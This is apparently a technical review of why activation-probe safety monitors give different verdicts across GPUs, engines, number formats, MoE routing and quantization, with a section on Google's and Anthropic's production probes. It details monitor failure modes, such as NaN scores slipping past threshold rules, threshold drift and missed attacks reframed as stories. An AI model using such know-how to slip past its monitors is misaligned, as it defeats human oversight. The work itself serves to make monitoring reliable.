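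None of these experiments included Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, so they don't show how closely a score from one of those chips would match a score from a GPU. ReproFuse's approach should in principle work on any chip with correct standard fp32 arithmetic. However, Cooper and colleagues tested it only on NVIDIA hardware and describe agreement across vendors as an open problem, because the software would also differ.

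### What a new GPU might do to a probe's verdicts

No published study appears to isolate the effect of the GPU model on probe verdicts. Khatri compared pairs of runs that shared a GPU with pairs that didn't, but the difference between their flip rates doesn't isolate the GPU's effect, because the two groups had different mixes of number formats. All the pairs that changed format on a single GPU involved bf16, the noisiest format, while about half of the pairs that changed GPU compared fp32 with fp16.

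At a rough guess, changing the GPU would flip about 0.14% of prompt verdicts, roughly as many as changing the batch size did in Khatri's tests. In bf16, each new batch size acted like a new random draw of rounding errors, and a new GPU is probably another draw of about the same size. LayerCast reduced the change in token margins between the A100 and L40S by a factor of about 3,500. If it reduced changes in probe scores by the same factor, the flip rate would fall to around one in 2.5 million.

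Both numbers rest on the assumption that noise from a new GPU harms a probe no more than noise from a new batch. An operator with both types of GPU could check this in an afternoon by running the same few thousand prompts on each, with the same software and batch size, and counting the verdicts that change. Generated text needs a separate test because Cooper and colleagues' bf16 answers diverged often.

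### Faulty chips

A hardware fault can make a GPU return a wrong number. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi, 2026) studies faults in tensor cores that multiply 8-bit integers. The cores' running totals have no error checking, so if a stray particle flips a bit in one, the GPU passes on the wrong total without warning.

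A flipped bit can do far more damage than rounding. Napolean and colleagues deliberately flipped one high-order bit in a medical language model, and its text changed for 85% of the questions it had answered correctly without the flip. They also built a checker that tests a matrix product AB = C by multiplying both sides by random vectors, which takes much less computation than repeating the whole product. It caught every fault they injected, but it reduced the medical model's throughput by 30%.

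Whole-number addition has no rounding, so changing the reduction order can't change the result. A mismatch in one of these 8-bit products therefore points to a fault or to different inputs. The cause is harder to tell with floating-point numbers, where the reduction order can also change the result. The best test is to repeat the run on the same GPU with the same batch. A difference caused by a fixed reduction order will recur, while one caused by a temporary fault almost certainly won't.

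## The same weights in different software

Researchers often train a probe on activations from a library such as Hugging Face's Transformers, which makes a model's internals easy to inspect. The finished probe may then run in a serving engine such as vLLM. *vLLM Hook v0* (2026) describes an IBM plug-in that lets safety checks read a model's internals while vLLM serves the model. Transformers and vLLM load the same weights but use different kernels and model code.

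Nobody appears to have measured how many verdicts change when a probe moves from one engine to another. Khatri used a single software stack and never split a model across GPUs. The closest measurements come from reinforcement learning, which also runs one set of weights in two engines. They compare token probabilities, so they show how large the numerical differences are but not how often a probe's verdict would flip.

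### Two engines reading one text

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to problems, and the software adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. A serving engine generates the answers because it is fast. A training engine then runs the same text through the same weights to calculate each token's probability. These probabilities should equal the serving engine's, and large differences can make the training collapse. Since both engines use the same text and weights, any difference comes from the software or the way it uses the hardware.

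Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared Transformers with vLLM in bf16 on about 12 million tokens. They measured the log-odds of each token, log(p / (1 − p)), which have the same units as a probe's score s. For Qwen1.5-14B, which is *dense* (it uses all its weights for every token), the difference in log-odds between the two engines had a standard deviation of 0.10.

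Changing the GPU has a similar effect. Cooper and colleagues found that the top token's lead typically moved by 0.063 logits between GPUs, although they measured a slightly different quantity in different models. If probe scores behave like token log-odds, moving a prompt probe to another engine would flip perhaps one or two verdicts in a thousand. This guess applies only to dense models.

The same data confirm that a tiny difference in probability can accompany an ordinary difference in score. In a second model, the typical shift in log-odds differed by less than a factor of two between uncertain and confident tokens, while the typical shift in log-probability differed by a factor of about 300,000.

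Some apparent differences come only from the precision at which a program reports its results. *Difference in Log Probabilities Between vLLM and HF Model in Identical Environment*, a thread on vLLM's forum, lists log-probabilities that differ by 0.001 to 0.002 between vLLM and Transformers on the same type of GPU. In three of the first four pairs, the Transformers value is exactly the vLLM value rounded to fp16. The remaining pair is nine fp16 steps apart, so the computations must have differed too.

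### Making the engines match

The vLLM team and the developers of TorchTitan, a training engine, eliminated the difference between the two engines for Qwen3 1.7B. According to vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, they checked every kernel call in the forward pass to ensure that both engines returned the same bits. For speed, vLLM uses *fused* operations, which do several steps in one kernel, such as an addition followed by RMSNorm. The teams imported these operations into TorchTitan and wrote the extra code needed to calculate training updates.

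The teams measured the remaining difference with the *KL divergence*, which is zero only if two probability distributions are identical, and it was 0.0 throughout the run. Because every forward kernel returned the same bits, the activations should have matched too. A probe should therefore have returned the same score in both engines, but the teams didn't test one.

The matched run took 2.4 times as long as an ordinary one. It used a small model on a single machine, without the compiler that vLLM normally uses for speed. It also required two copies of the model code, and the teams warn that a slight change to either copy would break the match.

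*IsoExec* (Jiang, August 2026) describes a more general method that connects vLLM to Megatron, another training engine. Both engines must follow an execution contract, which is a shared list of every choice that can affect the bits. For each part of the model, the contract fixes the kernel and its version, the number format of the running totals, and the number of parts in a split sum. The engines compare fingerprints of the contract before they start, and they install a kernel only if it has been shown to be exact for the number of GPUs in use.

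Jiang tested IsoExec on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 50 training steps on eight H100s. The average step took 25% longer, 1,534 seconds instead of 1,225. Jiang claims zero mismatch only for the operations that the contract covers, and says the overall difference in log-probabilities was reduced, not eliminated. The closer match did not meaningfully improve the model's rewards over those 50 steps, whereas the vLLM and TorchTitan teams had seen higher rewards over 100 steps with the smaller model.

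One problem Jiang had to solve affects activations directly. Some layers of this model replace attention with *Gated DeltaNet*, which keeps a running summary of the earlier tokens. When the software trains the model or reads a prompt, it usually processes the tokens in these layers in chunks. When it writes a reply, it updates the summary one token at a time. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, but Jiang found individual numbers in a layer's output that differed between them by up to 0.25.

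This makes it even harder to recheck a finished reply in a single pass. IsoExec first calculates the summary at each chunk boundary, then processes all the chunks in parallel, updating token by token within each. During generation, it resets the running summary to the same boundary values. In Jiang's tests, a layer took about 1.4 to 1.7 times as long with IsoExec as with the usual mixture of methods.

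### Dividing each layer among several GPUs

A server often runs one model on several GPUs, because the weights don't fit on one or because more GPUs make it faster. In *tensor parallelism*, each GPU holds part of every weight matrix. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) explains why changing the number of GPUs then changes the results, even with batch-invariant kernels.

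There are two ways to divide a matrix. If each GPU computes different entries of the output, every dot product stays whole, and the number of GPUs makes no difference. In the other arrangement, each GPU holds a slice of every dot product. With C GPUs, the product of the input X and the weights W becomes

XW = X₁W₁ + X₂W₂ + … + X_C W_C

Each GPU adds up its own slice, and a step called an *all-reduce* adds the C partial sums. Engines use this second arrangement for the last multiplication in the attention part and in the feed-forward part of each layer. The model adds both results to the activation that a probe reads.

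Suppose the four products in a sum are 256, 0, 1 and 1, and the hardware rounds to bf16 after every addition. One GPU adding from left to right gets 256, because each 1 disappears in rounding. If two GPUs each add two of the products, the first gets 256 and the second gets 2, so the total is 258. Batch-invariant kernels don't prevent this, since they only keep the order fixed inside each GPU.

Zhang and colleagues solve this by adding the numbers in a fixed binary tree. The software always adds the first to the second and the third to the fourth, then adds the two subtotals. One GPU can work through the whole tree, two GPUs can take half each, and four can take one number each. The additions are the same in every case, so the example always gives 258.

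A test of the method used Qwen3-8B and problems from the AIME'24 maths competition, with random sampling and a fixed seed. Each problem ran in 12 configurations, combining one, two, four or eight GPUs with batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. On average, ordinary bf16 inference produced 12 different texts per problem, batch-invariant kernels produced 7.87, and the tree method produced one.

The middle figure is close to the eight texts one would expect if the kernels had worked only with one or two GPUs. Those two settings would give one text each, while four and eight GPUs would each give three, one for each batch size. The all-reduce may add partial sums in different orders for different batch sizes when there are more than two GPUs, but with two it adds only two numbers, so their order doesn't matter. The problem may have been specific to that version of the software, since Xin and colleagues later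 found the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM batch-invariant on four GPUs.

The tree also removed the difference between engines. After Zhang and colleagues added it to vLLM and to FSDP, a common training system, vLLM on four GPUs gave exactly the same token probabilities as FSDP without tensor parallelism. This setup made responses from Qwen3-8B on four GPUs take 22% to 63% longer. Batch-invariant kernels added 10% to 33% and the tree added another 5% to 30%, all relative to ordinary inference.

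These results concern text and token probabilities. If both engines produce bitwise identical activations, a probe that runs the same way in each will return identical scores. Without the tree, the effect of the number of GPUs on a probe's verdicts is unknown.

### When rounding sends a token to a different expert

Rounding normally changes an activation only slightly, but in mixture-of-experts models it can occasionally cause a large change. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a *router* that scores each one for the current token. Only the k experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores.

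*Miles v0.1* (2026) gives the example of a serving engine that picks experts 2 and 7 while the training engine picks 2 and 8. Suppose the router's scores for experts 2, 7 and 8 are 3, 1.001 and 1. The layer's output is then

0.88 × (output of expert 2) + 0.12 × (output of expert 7)

If rounding lowers the score of expert 7 by 0.002, expert 8 takes its place with nearly the same weight, 0.12. The activation then changes by 0.12 times the difference between the two experts' outputs, which may be large. Higher precision makes such a switch less likely but doesn't make the resulting change smaller. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) points out that in models with k = 1, the whole output comes from a different expert after a switch.

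Different engines often route the same token to different experts. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated answers to 2,048 maths problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B in SGLang and ran the same text through Megatron. About 10% of the routers' choices differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. These figures include prompt tokens, so the problem can also affect a probe that reads only the prompt.

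Yu and colleagues found similar rates between Transformers and vLLM with a smaller model, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B. For the average token, the engines chose different experts in 3.69 of 24 layers, or 15%. They agreed in every layer for only 8% of tokens. The log-odds of tokens also differed much more between the engines than in the dense model:

| Difference in token log-odds between Transformers and vLLM | Dense (Qwen1.5-14B) | Mixture of experts (Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B) |
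|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Share of tokens that moved by more than 1 | 0.028% | 1.13% |
| Largest difference | 2.1 | 19.4 |

If probe scores follow the same pattern, a standard deviation three times as large would cause roughly three times as many verdict flips. The 1.13% of shifts that are large are a bigger concern for a probe. Ordinary rounding would almost never flip a verdict with a margin of 1 logit, but these shifts are more likely to. Khatri tested only dense models, so the low flip rates may not hold for mixture-of-experts models even when only the batch size changes.

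Expert switches at a given token explain only part of the difference there. Even where the engines chose the same experts in all 24 layers, the log-probabilities of candidate tokens varied about three times as much as in the dense model. Yu and colleagues suggest that switches at earlier tokens may be the cause, since they affect later tokens through attention. They couldn't check this properly because only 0.25% of tokens had no earlier switches.

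Ma and colleagues record the serving engine's choice of experts and make the training engine reuse it. The training engine still calculates the experts' weights from its own scores. This halved the KL divergence between the engines, from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the 0.00064 of a dense model. It also made tokens with a large difference in probability about ten times rarer. *Relax* (2026) reports a smaller reduction of about 38% on the same model, but it measured the difference in log-probabilities rather than KL divergence.

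An auditor could use the same method to recompute a probe score if the server had saved the routes. According to *Miles v0.1*, the record needs one 32-bit integer for each expert chosen, for every token but one. A 1,000-token text in a model with 24 layers and k = 4 would need about 384 kilobytes. Replaying the routes does not remove ordinary rounding differences, and nobody appears to have tested the method with a probe.

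### Activations from the wrong place

Probe scores can also differ between two engines because the engines return different quantities under the same name. In *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, Schmitt-Ulms warns of bugs caused by small mismatches between the activations in Transformers and in vLLM. The warning is about training draft models for speculative decoding, but it applies equally to probes, which also take activations as input.

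Normalization after the last layer is easy to mishandle. The Transformers library can return a list of activations from all the layers and, separately, the model's last activation. Hugging Face's *Model outputs* warns that the final entry in the list doesn't always equal the separate activation, because some models normalize or further process the last activation before returning it. vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* says that vLLM saves the last layer's output without this normalization.

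Suppose a probe was trained on normalized activations and has a bias of −2. For a certain prompt, w·x is 1.2, so the score is −0.8 and the probability is 0.31. If normalization divided every entry of x by 5, using the unnormalized activation by mistake raises w·x to 6, the score to 4 and the probability to 0.98. This mistake changes the score by 4.8 logits and will affect most other prompts too, whereas rounding in a dense model would typically change the score by a few hundredths of a logit.

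Programs can also number the same layer differently. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* reports that vLLM returned 37 sets of activations for Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers. The extra set is the input to the first layer. The output of the 18th layer is therefore number 18 in this list, counting from zero, but many programs number that layer 17. A probe given the neighboring layer's activation receives a vector of the right length, so the software reports no error.

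Even with the right layer, vLLM's extraction feature doesn't reproduce every production setting, because it requires the operator to turn off chunked prefill and by default saves only the prompt's activations. IBM's *vLLM.hook* claims that the activations its plug-in saves for all tokens are numerically equivalent to those from vLLM's own feature. Both methods run inside vLLM, so their agreement wouldn't show that either one matches Transformers.

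### Prompts that change without anyone noticing

A chat server wraps the user's words in a *chat template*, which adds a system prompt and markers for the start and end of each turn. A tokenizer then splits the result into tokens. If the template or the tokenizer changes, the model processes a different input.

The template also determines which token comes last. Khatri trained probes on plain text, so the last prompt token was part of the review or message. On a chat server, the last prompt token is usually part of a marker that opens the model's turn. A probe trained on the first kind of token and used on the second would read a very different activation, even if the user's words were the same.

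Llama 3.2's template inserts the date into the system prompt. Some of Cooper and colleagues' test runs continued past midnight, so runs that were supposed to be identical had different prompts. This made it seem that up to 37.6% of prompts gave different text on different GPUs, but the difference disappeared once they held the date constant. The templates of the other two models they tested contain no date.

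This result concerns generated text, but the date would also affect a probe. If a server screens a request on Monday and an auditor repeats it on Tuesday, the date in the prompt changes, and deterministic kernels cannot make the activations match. The auditor needs the exact tokens from Monday. vLLM's extraction feature saves the token IDs in the same file as the activations, which makes this mismatch easy to find.

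### Software updates

A software update can change the kernels, the model code or the template. Neither PyTorch nor cuBLAS guarantees identical results across versions. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) adds that results may differ between a CPU and a GPU, even with the same random seed.

When results do change, the cause can be hard to find. In *GPT2Model model output inconsistency between different transformers versions*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user ran the same script with different versions of Transformers and got different activations from a small GPT-2 model. The script padded a short text to 12 tokens, so a change in how Transformers handles padding could explain the difference, but the user's report doesn't establish the cause.

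An operator can usually distinguish rounding from a real mismatch by running a few dozen prompts in both versions. If the token IDs differ, the template or tokenizer has changed. If they match, the operator can compare the activations layer by layer. In bf16, rounding in a dense model should change them by about 1% of their length, while a wrong layer or missing normalization will usually cause a much larger change.

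Repeating the comparison in fp32, with TF32 turned off, helps when the cause of a difference is unclear. Rounding differences should shrink by a factor of thousands, but a difference caused by a mismatch will stay about the same size. Mixture-of-experts models may still show an occasional jump when two experts have almost equal scores, so a large difference at a few scattered tokens doesn't necessarily mean the code is wrong.

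## When the number format changes: overflow and quantized weights

Changing the number format usually just makes the rounding noise larger or smaller. But if some activations are too large for the new format, the model stops producing usable numbers. *Quantizing* a model, which means storing its weights or activations in 8 or 4 bits, also does more than change the noise, because it produces a slightly different model.

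### Gemma-3-4B in fp16

Khatri had to leave out Gemma-3-4B's fp16 runs because the model's activations exceeded 65,504, the largest number fp16 can hold. The prompt activations were still finite after the third layer, but every activation saved after the 17th, 26th and 34th layers was NaN ("not a number"), and so was every logit. This happened with every dataset and batch size. Khatri cites other users who attribute the overflow to how Gemma scales its token embeddings, combined with large weights in its normalization layers. T5, an older model, also overflowed in fp16.

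One oversized entry is enough to turn a token's whole activation into NaN within a layer. Near the top of fp16's range, neighbouring values are 32 apart, and anything from 65,520 upward rounds to infinity. If one entry of the activation becomes infinite, the number that RMSNorm divides by is infinite too. The ordinary entries become 0, and the infinite entry becomes infinity divided by infinity, which is NaN. The next matrix multiplication includes that entry in all of its dot products, and any sum that contains NaN is NaN.

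bf16 avoids the problem because it uses 8 of its 16 bits for the exponent, while fp16 uses only 5. An activation of 70,000 becomes infinity in fp16 but 70,144 in bf16. That is an error of 0.2%, which is coarse but harmless by comparison. fp16 is the less noisy format, but an operator can't assume that a new model will run in it.

### How NaN gets past a monitor

Any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false. If a monitor's rule is "block if the score is above the threshold", a request with a NaN score goes through without an error message. The opposite rule, "allow if the score is below the threshold, otherwise block", blocks every request with a NaN score, including harmless ones. For any other score, the two rules differ only when the score equals the threshold, so a programmer might choose either without thinking about it.

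Letting the request through may do little harm if the model has failed too, since it can't write a useful answer from NaN logits. Letting it through is more dangerous when only the probe's copy of the activation overflows. Suppose a server runs Gemma in bf16 but converts the activations to fp16 to save space before passing them to the probe. The model answers normally, but the probe receives infinities. One infinite entry makes a linear probe's score plus or minus infinity, depending on the sign of that entry's weight, and two infinite terms with opposite signs add up to NaN. A score of minus infinity is below any threshold, so both rules allow the request.

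The monitor should therefore check the score before comparing it:

1. If the score is NaN or infinite, return an error instead of a verdict.
2. Otherwise, block the request if the score is above the threshold.

Most programming languages have a function, often called *isfinite*, that checks whether a number is finite. The check has to run before any step that could hide the problem. In Python, `max(0.2, NaN)` returns 0.2, but `max(NaN, 0.2)` returns NaN, so a monitor that takes the highest of several scores this way could lose the NaN. The operator also has to decide what happens after an error, for example holding the request while the server recomputes the score in bf16.

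A probe can return a finite score even when the model has failed. In fp16, a probe on Gemma's third layer would have returned normal-looking scores, but those at generated positions would have been meaningless because the model had generated those tokens from NaN logits. Checking the logits as well catches this case.

### A quantized model is a different model

Quantization makes a model smaller and often faster. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model with 501 billion parameters, which would need about 1,000 gigabytes in a 16-bit format and about 250 in a 4-bit one. The company lists FP8 and NVFP4, which are 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats, among the features that let the model serve more requests.

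A common method for 8-bit integers (INT8), described in *When Flat Minima Fail* (2026), divides the largest absolute weight in a row by 127 to get a scale, then rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of that scale. If the largest weight is 0.635, the scale is 0.005, and a weight of 0.1234 becomes 25 × 0.005 = 0.125. With 4 bits and whole numbers from −7 to 7, the scale would be about 0.091, and the same weight would become 1 × 0.091, which is 26% too small. Practical 4-bit methods reduce the error by giving each small group of weights its own scale.

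Changing the reduction order affects a score only through rounding, so with exact arithmetic every order would give the same score. Quantization changes the weights themselves, so running the quantized weights in fp32, or even in exact arithmetic, wouldn't restore the original model's score.

Quantizing activations can add far more noise than changing the batch size. *Unleashing Low-Bit Inference on Ascend NPUs* (2026) reports signal-to-noise ratios for Qwen3-8B's activations in several formats. With 4-bit integers, the ratio was below 10 decibels in nearly all layers, which means an error of more than 32% of the activation's length. Changing the batch size in bf16 moved the same model's activations by about 1%. These figures aren't fully comparable, because the first measures the error from quantizing at each layer and the second measures the error accumulated by the time a probe reads the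 activation. In the same paper, the 8-bit floating-point formats were more consistent across layers than INT8.

Quantization error can also push scores in one direction. Rounding noise raises about as many scores as it lowers, but quantized weights stay the same for every request, so they may raise most scores a little. Suppose they raise all scores by 0.2 logits, and the density of scores at the threshold is 0.02 per logit, as in the earlier example. Then 0.4% of verdicts change, or 4,000 in a million, all from "no" to "yes". The number of alarms rises by 4,000, compared with a typical change of about 20 from rounding noise.

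### Tests of probes on quantized models

The most direct evidence comes from *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026). Duan trained linear probes on bf16 activations from Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. Duan then ran the probes unchanged on versions of both models quantized to INT8 and to NF4, a 4-bit format. For Qwen only, Duan also tested two methods that quantize just the weights and one that quantizes both weights and activations to 8 bits.

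Duan made 840 comparisons, one for each combination of model, task, format, layer and training sample. The median change in AUROC was between −0.002 and −0.006, depending on the kind of quantization. AUROC never fell below 0.70, Duan's limit for a usable probe, and it fell by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of comparisons. Fine-tuning caused drops that large in 43% to 54% of comparisons. The worst results came from fine-tuning a model already in NF4, so an operator shouldn't assume that a quantized model is safe to fine-tune without retesting the probe.

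This is good evidence that quantization mostly preserves a probe's ranking of harmful and harmless prompts, at least in dense models. But AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it doesn't show how many classifications change.

A fixed threshold can fail badly after an ordinary model update, even when AUROC hardly changes. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with an updated version. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and at least halved in one, with the largest rise from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, and none of the 18 probes counted as outdated by Duan's criteria.

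A uniform shift in scores can produce such a rise. If harmless scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If they all rise by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 above the new mean and flags 15% of harmless prompts. If harmful scores rise by the same amount, the ranking does not change. Shire and Kim found that the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores after the update predicted the change to within a factor of 1.5 in about 90% of 63 comparisons.

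Shire and Kim didn't test quantization, so their figures don't show how far it would move a threshold. They cite a concurrent study of compressed models in which a harm probe with a fixed threshold flagged fewer prompts after *pruning*, which sets some of the weights to zero. No published study appears to have counted how many verdicts change when a safety probe moves from a 16-bit model to an FP8, INT8 or INT4 version, and Duan didn't test FP8.

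### What search results show about margins

Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It*. They used the same kinds of model for classification and for *retrieval*, in which a model ranks documents or images by their similarity to a query. Rounding the weights to 4 bits changed 3% to 6% of classification answers but 33% to 46% of first search results.

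Their explanation is a quantity called the *separation ratio*:

separation ratio = g₂ / 2ε

Here g₂ is the gap between the two highest scores, and ε is the largest change that quantization makes to any score for that input. At worst, the top score falls by ε and the second rises by ε, so the top result cannot be overtaken if the gap is at least 2ε. Suppose the top two scores are 0.80 and 0.77 and ε is 0.02. Then g₂/(2ε) = 0.03/0.04 = 0.75, and the scores could become 0.78 and 0.79, which would reverse their order.

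When the ratio is below 1, a reversal is possible but not certain. At lower ratios, a smaller error can cause one and more candidates are close enough to take first place, so the ratio predicts how many results change. Across 2,118 configurations, the median ratio had a rank correlation of −0.88 with the share of changed results, compared with −0.58 for the median gap alone and +0.05 for the median ε. The typical classification input had a ratio of 5.73, compared with 0.081 for retrieval. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to training, which separates the correct class from every other class but separates a matching document from only a sample of the others.

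The same reasoning applies to a probe's margin, except that the threshold doesn't move. The verdict therefore stays the same if the margin is larger than the change in that one score, without the factor of 2. The high retrieval rates don't apply to probes, because a probe has a single threshold, while thousands of documents may compete for first place.

If quantization raises every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, so a search engine's results wouldn't change. But a probe compares each score to a fixed threshold, and some scores can cross it. An operator can't detect this from the separation ratio.

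One test in the study comes closer to a safety probe. Zhou and colleagues trained linear probes on full-precision outputs from a small text model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, and kept them fixed while quantizing the model. Quantizing to 4 bits changed 4.8%, 6.4% and 14.8% of the probes' answers on three datasets, and quantizing to 3 bits changed 25% to 44%. These rates are much higher than the 0.14% that Khatri measured for a change of batch size in bf16. However, the probes chose among several categories rather than answering yes or no, and the quantization method was the simplest available. In the study's image classifiers, the best of the other methods more than halved the rate. A safety probe might change far fewer than 4.8% of its answers, but there is no evidence that the rate would be close to 0.14%.

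### Recalibrating, retraining or refusing

Changing the threshold cannot fix an overflow, because a NaN score is neither above nor below any threshold. Khatri recommends detecting configurations that overflow and refusing to use them. The operator can run the model in bf16 or fp32 instead.

The easiest remedy for a quantized model is to recalibrate the threshold, which needs no new labels. The operator runs a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and sets the threshold so that it flags the target share of them, such as 1%. In nine comparisons, Shire and Kim found that recalibration brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, only about ten prompts score above the threshold, so chance alone can easily leave the true rate anywhere from 0.7% to 1.3%.

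The stored prompts must also resemble real traffic. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) warns that a threshold set on one dataset doesn't transfer to another. On a separate set of prompts, its probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

Recalibration restores the number of false alarms, but the two models may still flag different prompts. It also can't help if quantization has brought the scores of harmful and harmless prompts closer together. To check for this, the operator has to run labelled harmful prompts through the new model and count how many the probe still flags.

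If the probe catches too few, the operator can retrain it on the quantized model's activations, which requires labelled examples of both kinds. In 42 tests on updated models, Duan found that retraining typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. Another method, which needs no labels, runs the same prompts through both models and learns a mapping from the new activations back to the old ones. This repaired all 111 probes that needed it in Duan's tests of fine-tuned models, but Duan judged the repairs by AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. When Shire and Kim tried one version of the method, the false-alarm rate at the old threshold was still wrong by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases. Both retrained and remapped probes therefore need a new threshold.

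Some probes may need less repair. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes probes whose inputs are the angles between a text's activations and those of several hundred fixed example texts, rather than the activations themselves. After an update, the operator runs the example texts through the new model, so changes that affect all texts alike partly cancel. These probes kept more of their AUROC after updates than standard probes did, but the threshold would still need checking.

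The operator could also keep the 16-bit model to rescore prompts near the threshold. When Zhou and colleagues sent the quarter of inputs with the smallest gaps to the full-precision model, they recovered 85% to 93% of the lost classification accuracy with about 47% of the compute needed to run everything at full precision. To adapt this to a probe, the operator would run sample prompts through both models and find the 99th percentile of the size of the score changes. The 16-bit model would then rescore any prompt whose score is closer to the threshold than that. Nobody appears to have tested this with a safety probe, and it requires enough memory for both models.

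All of these remedies apply to future screening. An auditor who wants to recompute an old verdict from a 16-bit server needs the original weights, because a 4-bit copy may fit on a smaller GPU, but its score would come from a different model.

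## Probes in production at Google and Anthropic

Google and Anthropic have published detailed descriptions of activation probes built for live traffic. Neither appears to have published how often the same text gets a different verdict on different hardware, but the probes' designs allow a rough estimate. Unlike Khatri's probes, the companies' probes combine scores from many tokens and can pass cases to a larger model for the final decision.

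### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read only the model's input, which may be a short question, a conversation or nearly a million tokens of code. They use activations from one layer halfway through the model, and the best probes pass each token's activation through a small neural network before scoring it.

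The main difficulty was combining the token scores. A linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks placed in long code, because a few harmful tokens hardly changed the average. A probe that used only the highest-scoring tokens missed 0.4% of these attacks but flagged 7.8% of harmless long prompts. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that computes a weighted average over every window of 10 consecutive tokens, with weights that depend on the activations, and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of the attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts.

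The overall error measure counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. By this measure, the selected probe's error was 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier and 3.71% for the smaller Flash Lite. Running the probe cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as running the language models. However, the probe still missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

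Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with Flash, using two thresholds:

- if the score is at or below the lower threshold, the system treats the prompt as harmless;
- if it is at or above the upper threshold, the system treats the prompt as an attack;
- if it is in between, Flash decides.

At the best setting, the combination made fewer errors than either part alone, although the error bars overlap. This setting sends 8% of prompts to Flash according to the main text, but about 3% according to an appendix. The research informed the probes that now run in user-facing versions of Gemini, but Google hasn't disclosed which design or thresholds they use.

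### Anthropic's two designs

The probes that Cunningham and colleagues tested in 2025 also read only the prompt. Their best cheap version converts each token's score into a probability p and keeps an *exponential moving average* (EMA), in which the newest token counts for half:

EMAₜ = 0.5 × pₜ + 0.5 × EMAₜ₋₁

A prompt's score is the highest value that the average reaches. Prompts that score below a single threshold count as harmless, and a large classifier decides the rest. This cost less than a tenth as much as running the large classifier on every prompt. There was no significant loss of performance on a fixed test set, but nobody had yet attacked the probes directly.

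*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system whose linear probe monitors the whole exchange and scores Claude's reply as it is written. The probe uses activations from every layer at once. In a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, this takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. In training, the probe averages its logits over 16 tokens. In use, it takes an exponential moving average instead, which requires storing only one number between tokens.

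If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange. The system then combines the two logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

Anthropic ran this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic for a month starting December 1, 2025, in a *shadow deployment*, a trial in which a system normally scores real traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. The full system used about a fortieth as much compute as an earlier design that ran a larger classifier on every exchange. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra compute at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4 traffic. Paid attackers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts.

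### How combining scores changes the noise

Neither company reports how rounding noise affects a combined score, but it can be derived from the designs. Suppose rounding shifts each token's score by a typical amount σ, independently of the other tokens. An average with weights a₁, a₂, …, aₖ that add up to 1 then has a typical shift of

σ × √(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₖ²)

With equal weights, the noise is σ/√k, so averaging over 100 tokens reduces it by a factor of ten. A maximum keeps the noise of the highest-scoring token, and a maximum over rolling averages keeps the noise of one window's average. For an EMA in which the newest token has weight α, the squared weights add up to α/(2 − α), which is 1/3 when α is 0.5.

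| How the probe combines token scores | Typical shift in the result |
|---|---|
| Highest single token | σ |
| Highest EMA with α = 0.5 (Anthropic, 2025) | 0.58σ |
| Highest average over 10 tokens (Google's selected probe, if the weights are equal) | 0.32σ |
| Average over 16 tokens (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, in training) | 0.25σ |
| Average over 1,000 tokens | 0.03σ |

In the second row, σ is the shift in a token's probability, because that design averages probabilities instead of logits. Google's weights are generally unequal, and if one token has nearly all the weight in its window, the shift in the window's weighted average is close to σ. The weights depend on the activations, so rounding changes them slightly too.

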